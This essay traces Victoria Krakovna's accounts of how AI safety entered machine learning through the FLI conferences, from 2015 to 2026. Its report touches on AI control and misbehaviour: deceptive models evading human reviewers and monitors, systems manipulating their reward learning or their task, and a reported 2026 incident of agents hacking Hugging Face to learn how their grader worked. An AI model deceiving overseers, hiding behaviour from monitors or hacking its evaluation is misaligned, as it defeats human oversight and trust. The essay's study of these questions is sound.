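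Steunebrink's slides also record part of the drafting of the Asilomar Principles. An early draft on self-improvement required any system that modifies itself to retain "verifiable safety of the full new system", which Steunebrink called "wrong and unsafe". A newer draft required "strict safety and control measures", a phrase that remains in principle 22. He thought this still missed the point, which was to get the system to understand how its actions could lead to ethical violations.

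Steunebrink accepted that reversing a change works only if the damage is repairable and the system lets people reverse it. People would have to finish teaching a system its ethical constraints before it became able to stop them from pressing the off switch, and he called that moment the "deadline of control". He proposed testing the system's understanding repeatedly during the teaching, but a system could pass every test and still fail at something the testers hadn't imagined.

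### Recognising the unfamiliar

Anomaly detection is a system's ability to recognise inputs or situations unlike those it was trained on. Krakovna introduced it with Donald Rumsfeld's remark about known unknowns and unknown unknowns. The standard guarantees of machine learning hold only if new data come from the same source as the training data, but a system may still give a confident answer when they don't. The four researchers on her slides disagreed about what a system should do instead.

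Percy Liang's group let the system answer "don't know". Ordinary training aims for a low average error, but Liang, Steinhardt and Khani (2017) pointed out in *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning* that a system that fails on 1% of cases may be in serious trouble if an adversary can steer it towards those cases. Their program would ideally answer only when all the models that perfectly fit the training data agree. Checking every model is slow, so the program picks two at random and returns "don't know" if they differ.

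The group also estimated a model's error rate without knowing the correct answers. If a car has three sensors that make mistakes independently, they are probably right when they agree, and their pattern of disagreement over many cases shows how often each is wrong. Steinhardt and Liang (2016) showed in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* that such estimates can hold even for data very different from the training data.

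Krakovna summarized the work as showing that good predictions are possible "even without assuming where your test data comes from". That is true, but the methods rely on other assumptions instead. The abstaining program works only if one of its candidate models is perfect. The error estimate works only if the independence still holds in the new setting, so it would fail if fog blinded all three sensors at once. Liang and colleagues ended by asking whether they could weaken the assumptions.

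Tom Dietterich's group at Oregon State put a monitor in front of the classifier to raise an alarm when an input belonged to no known category. In *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds*, Fern, Dietterich and colleagues (2017) began with conformal prediction, a standard method that outputs a set of labels with a chosen probability of containing the right one. The set should be empty when the input is something new. They trained an image network on cats, dogs, fictional animals and string beans, then gave it mushrooms, and ran similar tests on other data, including handwritten digits. They concluded that the standard method could not reliably detect unknown unknowns.

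Krakovna's line on Dietterich describes the monitor but omits this result. The group then compared eight anomaly detectors on 25,685 test sets and found one, Isolation Forest, slightly better than the rest. They left open what a system should do after an alarm, an important question for a system driving a car at speed. The detection problem proved more tractable. In *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Dietterich (2021) presented a way to detect new categories with guarantees.

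Fuxin Li, who worked on adversarial examples (images designed to fool a network), advised never extrapolating. Li (2017), in *Characterizing adversarial examples in deep networks with convolutional filter statistics*, showed a photograph of a panda that a network classified correctly with 99% confidence and, after a tiny alteration, as a goldfish with 95% confidence. He argued that adding such images to the training data "never ends", because attackers can always make more. His detector instead rejected images that produced unusual statistics inside the network. It was right 83.3% of the time on slightly altered photographs with one network, 90.7% with another, and 97.3% on a cruder type of fake.

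With those figures, the detector would raise many false alarms in ordinary use, where attacks are rare. If it is right 90.7% of the time on genuine and adversarial images alike, and ten images in 10,000 are adversarial, it would catch about nine of them and wrongly reject about 930 genuine ones. An attacker who knows about the detector can also try to fool it along with the network. In her ICLR report, which the Future of Life Institute republished in May 2017, Krakovna concluded that attacks were still ahead of defences, though defenders were starting to catch up.

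Brian Ziebart's system would always answer, but cautiously. Most methods fit the training data exactly and use a convenient approximation of the true penalty for errors. Ziebart (2017), in *Pessimism is Great for Machine Learning!*, instead kept the true penalty, so that mistaking a dog for a car could count five times as much as mistaking it for a cat, and trained against the worst data that still matched the main statistics of the sample. In one test, locating cows in photographs, the pessimistic method made 9 errors, while two standard methods made 18 and 23. This caution may not cover a real surprise, because the imagined worst case must still resemble past observations.

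### Weapons, jobs and policy

The governance projects Krakovna reported were mostly attempts to define terms and aims. Heather Roff was working on "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons at the tactical, operational and strategic levels. A general may approve a campaign plan while software picks the individual targets, so control at one level doesn't guarantee it at another. Peter Asaro asked who is responsible for what such a weapon does, which requires definitions of autonomy, agency and liability. The commander may not have foreseen a killing, the programmer may not have intended it, and a court cannot usefully punish the machine. Clear definitions would help a government limit these weapons, but wouldn't give it a reason to do so.

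Moshe Vardi's project was an interdisciplinary summit on job automation. Nick Bostrom was deriving aims for policy during a transition to machine intelligence. Krakovna listed these aims as efficiency, coordination and the common good. They can conflict. For example, a country that hurries to get the benefits of AI makes it harder for its rivals to agree on a slower and safer pace.

### The 2017 list and Google DeepMind's 2025 agenda

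Eight years later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. Krakovna is one of the paper's 23 core contributors, so it is better evidence of the laboratory's priorities than of her own.

Good human feedback remained scarce. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed learning a reward function from users' feedback and then training an agent to maximise it, which still leaves people to judge what the agent does. Krueger's *Technical Workshop Summary*, from FLI's next conference in 2019, included the claim that "human feedback is not scalable". Shah and colleagues start from the same difficulty, that a system more capable than its supervisor is hard to supervise, and becomes harder to supervise as the gap widens. They propose "amplified oversight", in which AI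 helps people to judge AI. This is close to the step in Christiano's 2017 plan where expert and agent work together.

Deception is the largest addition. Evans's work deals with a machine that misunderstands the person, while Shah and colleagues also worry about one that knowingly gives a wrong answer and gets it past human reviewers. The 2017 anomaly detectors would be little use here, because the input can be ordinary. Google DeepMind therefore plans a second line of defence in case training fails. It would treat the AI system as an "untrusted insider", limit what the system can reach and monitor what it does. This gives Weller's police a more central job than they had in 2017. Shah and colleagues also warn against using the monitor's verdicts in training, since the system might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

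Apart from the weapons projects, Krakovna's slides had little about people who use AI to do harm. Misuse is one of the two main subjects of the 2025 paper, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, limits on who may use them and security against theft of the model. The slides also left out interpretability, the subject of her thesis, and side effects, the unintended changes a system makes while doing its task. She was working on side effects by the time of Krueger's summary. Interpretability and monitoring appeared in the Future of Life Institute's much longer January 2017 survey of research, which her slides linked to, so the omission reflects her selection of funded projects more than ignorance in the field.

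Some of the 2017 subjects are now peripheral. Shah and colleagues put "structural risks", which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, outside the paper's scope because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions. They grant that some approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but doubt that these will be ready in time, since they think very capable AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. They also find it plausible that AI systems will automate AI research and set off runaway progress. Their plan covers some aspects of recursive improvement but leaves goal drift, in which a system's goals change over time, to future work.

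## Krakovna's account of how the field changed, set against other evidence

Krakovna assessed the two conferences in only a few sentences of the December 2017 podcast from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). She called Puerto Rico "a real game changer" because it made AI safety more mainstream and connected the people working on it with machine learning researchers. She thought Asilomar had built on that. Her two reasons need different evidence, since a subject can become respectable in a field even if its specialists have little contact with the field's other researchers.

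Krakovna valued the Asilomar Principles, which gave researchers and others a shared statement of their aims. She also valued the contact between disciplines. *Anca Dragan Interview* (Conn, 2017) quotes a Berkeley computer scientist who also thought the mixture of people was a big highlight. Krakovna's other favourite was the workshop for grant recipients, because it offered "a concrete discussion of research" and "not just abstract discussions of the future". She hoped for more technical events of this kind.

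FLI used the podcast to announce a second round of grants, for research relevant to AGI and superintelligence. Krakovna said that AI safety had "really caught on in the past two years", so FLI could concentrate on long-term safety, "still the most neglected area". Tegmark went further and said there was virtually no funding for safety research on superintelligence. These claims suited a funder launching a second programme, because they suggested that the first had worked and that more funding was needed.

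As an organiser, Krakovna was well placed to see who accepted invitations, who had never met before and who stayed in touch. She also had a stake in how much the field had changed, because she had helped found FLI and run both events. Her reports from the large machine learning conferences are a useful check on her account, because FLI did not choose the guests there and she had no grants to announce.

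### Three years of NIPS

Almost 4,000 people attended NIPS in December 2015, nearly twice as many as the year before. The main safety event Krakovna described was a symposium called "Algorithms Among Us", which she and others from FLI had helped to organise. Its panels covered the near-term effects of AI, the timing of general AI and research priorities. Yann LeCun likened the steps remaining before general AI to mountains in fog, where a traveller can see some peaks but not how many lie behind them. Shane Legg thought that the media exaggerated how close the dangers were, and that the research problems got too little thought and money. He recommended work on keeping a system's goals stable, making systems interruptible and containing them during tests.

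Less than a year after the closed meeting in San Juan, prominent researchers were discussing the same questions in public at their field's main conference. The symposium is the most direct link between Puerto Rico and NIPS. But FLI people worked on both the meeting and the symposium, so the symposium is better evidence of what FLI could get onto a programme than of what most of the 4,000 attendees wanted to hear.

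The following year Krakovna found more safety material at a conference that had grown to almost 6,000 people. A symposium on law and a workshop on interpretability dealt with near-term problems, and a workshop called "Reliable ML in the Wild" also covered long-term ones. She listed six papers relevant to long-term safety. One was about how a system still learning its reward function might manipulate the learning process. Another proposed an "intrinsic fear" model for systems that forget rare disasters and so repeat them. The model would estimate how close the system was to a catastrophe.

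Six papers is a small number, and only two were in the main conference. Four were about learning a reward function from people or related problems, and Krakovna hoped for more variety the next year. Attendance had also risen by half, so attention to safety had to grow by half just to keep its share.

Krakovna concluded from NIPS 2017 that near-term safety "is now mainstream and long-term safety is slowly going mainstream", an assessment the Future of Life Institute republished in a newsletter. She pointed to several papers that had earned talks in the main programme and to a workshop on aligned AI, which Dragan and four others organised. According to *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, by Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues, the organisers wanted to know how to build learning systems that reliably do what a user intends, even in unforeseen situations.

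David Abel, a researcher outside FLI, had a similar impression that safety research was "starting to mix with the broader machine learning community". He added that machine learning researchers had cared about some of the same problems for a while, but with different motives, methods and vocabulary. If so, some of the apparent converts already cared about these problems and had only learned that safety researchers used different names for them.

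Krakovna's assessment in her NIPS report is more careful than her podcast remarks from about the same time. On the podcast, she credited the Puerto Rico conference with making "AI safety" mainstream, without saying which kind. In the NIPS report, she described near-term safety, which had never been the main target of the ridicule, as having become mainstream. She claimed only slow progress for the long-term work that had brought her into the field.

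### Whether the two kinds of safety compete

In her January 2018 essay, Krakovna argued that there was little conflict between near-term and long-term safety work. She considered whether the two might compete for media attention, funding or talent.

Media attention was the one real trade-off, and Krakovna was willing to give up long-term safety's share of it. Most articles about advanced AI were alarmist and illustrated with Terminators, which did harm because researchers who saw them rejected the caricature without encountering the actual arguments. She would have been "very happy" for journalists to stop writing about superintelligence and cover the safety and ethics of existing systems instead. By "mainstream" she meant accepted by researchers rather than well known to the public. FLI has since sought public attention through campaigns such as its call for a ban on superintelligence.

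Krakovna described funding for work on advanced AI and on today's problems as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". She said donors such as Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project cared specifically about advanced AI and would not have spent the money on today's problems. FLI's first grants had even paid for some near-term work on economics and law, but that example also weakens her argument, because it shows that one budget could fund either kind of work. A month earlier, she had welcomed FLI's decision to move its next round towards long-term research. FLI did have to choose between the two, although near-term researchers lost little if, as Tegmark said, they could now find money elsewhere.

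Krakovna argued that long-term safety was still too small to have drawn many people away from other work, and that it attracted people with different motives. Someone who cares mainly about social justice is more likely to study biased algorithms, while someone concerned mainly with the distant future is more likely to study superintelligence. Her argument was reasonable in 2018, though she gave no figures, and it gets weaker as the field grows.

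She also thought the two kinds of work helped each other, since interpretability and adversarial examples matter for both present and future systems. The Safe ML workshop at ICLR in 2019, which she co-organised, tested that idea. About 100 people came. Of the 35 accepted papers, Krakovna classed five as long-term safety and 30 as near-term, including 14 on adversarial examples. David Krueger, another organiser of the NIPS workshop on aligned AI, presented one of the five, which showed that a learning system can have an incentive to change its task instead of doing it well. For instance, a household robot predicting whether its owner will want coffee could wake the owner early to make the prediction easier.

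Even at a workshop designed for both communities, only one paper in seven was about long-term safety. The panellists agreed that interpretability would help with every safety problem, but warned that a solution to a near-term problem might not be general enough for its long-term counterpart. For example, a defence against doctored photographs may do nothing for a system with the wrong goal. If so, the two communities can help each other less than Krakovna expected.

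### After ChatGPT

By about 2024, Krakovna was describing the early conferences more modestly. In *Current Issues in AI Safety*, a panel discussion hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, she recalled that people in safety and machine learning had been "very separate communities" and that it took a lot of work "just to get them to talk to each other". She said that many more machine learning researchers were now taking safety seriously, and she connected this with the arrival of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. But she said she still often met people in the field who insisted that AI systems were only tools and could not have goals.

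Krueger, by then a professor at Cambridge, was on the same panel and remembered a longer struggle. When he began his graduate studies in Montreal in 2013, he hoped that machine learning researchers would have good reasons for not worrying about AI escaping human control. He found that they had never thought about it and considered it silly. He said they were "very hostile" when Russell's warnings and Bostrom's book reached them about a year later. In his view, it took the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 to stop people from treating the subject as a crazy idea that no serious researcher believed.

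A late 2025 article in Transformer, *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, gives similar accounts. Krueger told the magazine that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment, making AI systems act in accordance with human values, as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their attitude to people's suspicion of religious recruiters. She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in universities. Krueger appears in both sources, so together they provide only two people's accounts, but Saphra's agreement makes it harder to attribute his to one bad experience.

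Krakovna described long-term safety as going mainstream in 2017, while Krueger and Saphra described it as still fringe years later, probably because they were looking at different people. Krakovna was watching conference programmes and the senior researchers who came to FLI's events. Asilomar had about one guest for every forty people at NIPS a month earlier, and many of those guests were not machine learning researchers. Krueger and Saphra were describing academics in general. Krueger had helped to run the workshop that Krakovna took as a sign of progress in 2017, but he evidently didn't think one good workshop meant that his colleagues had changed their minds.

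The claim that Puerto Rico integrated the two communities has held up less well. According to Transformer, safety researchers went on to form a separate community with its own training programmes, donors and online forums. Krueger reported in 2023 that many safety researchers outside universities did not publish at machine learning conferences, and that some told him everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also pays for much of that separate community, so the magazine had little to gain from the criticism. Still, the separation has changed since 2014, as Krakovna and many others now do safety research inside the companies that build the most capable systems.

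Krakovna's more recent statements focus more on what people should do about the risks than on whether they take them seriously. In a LessWrong comment from late 2025 or 2026, she wrote that racing to AGI is bad and that she supports regulation to help developers coordinate against it. She was unsure about pushing for a pause now. She expected that in a few years there would be more solid evidence of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, and that AI could do some of the safety research during a pause. She thought a pause probably could not last indefinitely, and that calling for one too early could look like crying wolf and use up political support. She had signed FLI's 2023 letter calling for a pause, but in hindsight it seemed "a bit premature" to her.

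She is now more cautious about timing than the institute she co-founded. Google DeepMind benefits commercially from every year without a pause, although she states on her Bluesky profile, vkrakovna, that her views are her own. A bigger difficulty is deciding what would trigger a conditional pause. On the FAR.AI panel she had asked for concrete "red lines", meaning behaviour that would show developers they were too close to a dangerous system. Her newest LessWrong post may describe a candidate. It opens with an incident from July 2026, in which about a thousand of OpenAI's internal AI agents coordinated to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the program grading them worked.

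### What changed in the room

Other attendees also saw a change at the conferences, but they disagreed about what it was. Nate Soares flew to Puerto Rico expecting to argue with people who denied that superintelligent machines were a serious risk. He wrote for MIRI that July that he instead found a "rapidly-formed consensus" that many challenges lay ahead, and a shared wish to work on them. He called the conference the turning point.

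The wording of that consensus is weak enough for almost anyone to accept, and FLI had picked the guests. Soares also had a financial interest, since MIRI had received $300,000 directly from FLI's grants and opened its summer fundraiser the day after his article. His surprise is still some evidence, because he had expected objections from this particular group. He attributed some of the momentum to earlier meetings, blogs and outreach rather than to the conference.

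Staff from the charity evaluator GiveWell, where the Open Philanthropy Project began, were also in San Juan. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) describes their search for sophisticated arguments against preparing for the risks, which included attending the conference and contacting senior computer scientists. They were largely unconvinced by the objections they found. There may have been no better ones, or the people who could have made them may never have studied the question closely enough to try.

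Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, thought Asilomar was a wildly successful attempt to make AI safety a normal subject, even if it changed no one's mind. Sessions on jobs, weapons and biased algorithms gave cautious researchers a respectable reason to come, and there they heard eminent people call for safety research and saw the audience applaud. He wrote that this created common knowledge that everyone agreed the research was valuable, whether or not they really did.

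Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose that 40 of 100 researchers privately think long-term safety is worth studying, but each believes that only five colleagues agree and would speak up only if at least 30 agreed. All 40 keep quiet, which reinforces their mistaken belief. If they then see 40 hands go up at a conference, they can all speak freely, although nobody's opinion of AI has changed. Alexander's story of the postdoc and the professor, each hiding the same interest, is an example.

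His explanation fits both the consensus that Soares encountered in 2015 and the indifference that Krueger remembered. It may also explain why the conferences alone could not have changed the wider field. Only attendees heard the applause, and FLI's confidentiality rules limited what they could repeat outside. The open letter and the Principles could reach more people but not convey the atmosphere, so readers had to guess how much each signer meant.

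### Whether the conferences caused the change

Krakovna saw more safety research after the conferences than before. This is consistent with the conferences having helped, but other things were pushing the field the same way. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, months before Puerto Rico, and Soares named Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman among the people who used it as a guide. Musk might have funded safety research without any conference, but Soares thought Musk gave the $10 million because he was impressed by how quickly the AI researchers were turning to the problem. The gift went to an open competition run by the conference's organisers.

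Rapid progress in AI itself may have mattered more than the book, because it made the question of what happens if AI research succeeds harder to dismiss. Krueger became convinced in 2012 that powerful AI might arrive within his lifetime, after early successes in deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) and an online course by Geoffrey Hinton. FLI events played no part in this. Krakovna also noticed how fast the field was moving. At NIPS in 2015 she watched videos of robots falling over as they tried to open doors in a contest that summer, followed by a demonstration of newer robots opening doors and screwing caps onto bottles.

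The field also gained new laboratories and money. OpenAI launched in December 2015, with Musk among its backers and $1 billion in pledges. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017, more than four times the value of FLI's first round of grants. Open Philanthropy's interest predated Puerto Rico, since GiveWell had been discussing the subject informally for several years. But when GiveWell's staff heard about the conference, they paused their investigation into why mainstream computer scientists paid so little attention to the arguments. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* later called FLI's grant competition "an important step" for a nascent field.

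GiveWell was also unsure what signers of the open letter had meant to endorse, but argued that this hardly mattered. It reasoned that if the signers were worried about losing control of AI, others should worry too, and if they had signed without thinking about it, the people best placed to examine the danger were not doing so, which was another reason to act. By this reasoning, almost any response except a public disclaimer would have strengthened the case. The letter therefore helped persuade a major funder without establishing what AI researchers believed.

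Dario Amodei and five colleagues released *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016, and its influence is the hardest to separate from FLI's. They described safety as a set of ordinary machine learning problems, such as how a robot can explore without doing irreversible damage. A researcher could work on these without an opinion on superintelligence. That October, in the Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI unconference on machine learning* (2016), Krakovna recommended the paper to readers who wanted a detailed overview of technical safety research. She chose it over the research priorities that FLI had published less than two years before.

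Yet the paper was not independent of the Puerto Rico conference. Two of its six authors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, were also working on research that FLI had funded after the conference, and Steinhardt later helped to organise the workshop on aligned AI at NIPS 2017. This is the kind of influence one would expect from Krakovna's account, with a conference leading to grants and the grant-holders bringing the subject to the field's main venues. But Steinhardt was already advising Open Philanthropy by August 2015, and Christiano was working with MIRI that year, so both might well have done similar work anyway.

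Without Puerto Rico, there would have been no open letter, no grants in the form they took, and no early public sign that eminent AI researchers considered safety a respectable subject. The book, the progress in deep learning and most of the interested researchers would have been there anyway. The conference probably made the change among senior researchers happen sooner, though nobody can say by how much. "Game changer" fairly describes its effect on them, allowing for an organiser's pride, but overstates its effect on the rest of machine learning, where Krakovna later credited language models with a large part of the change.
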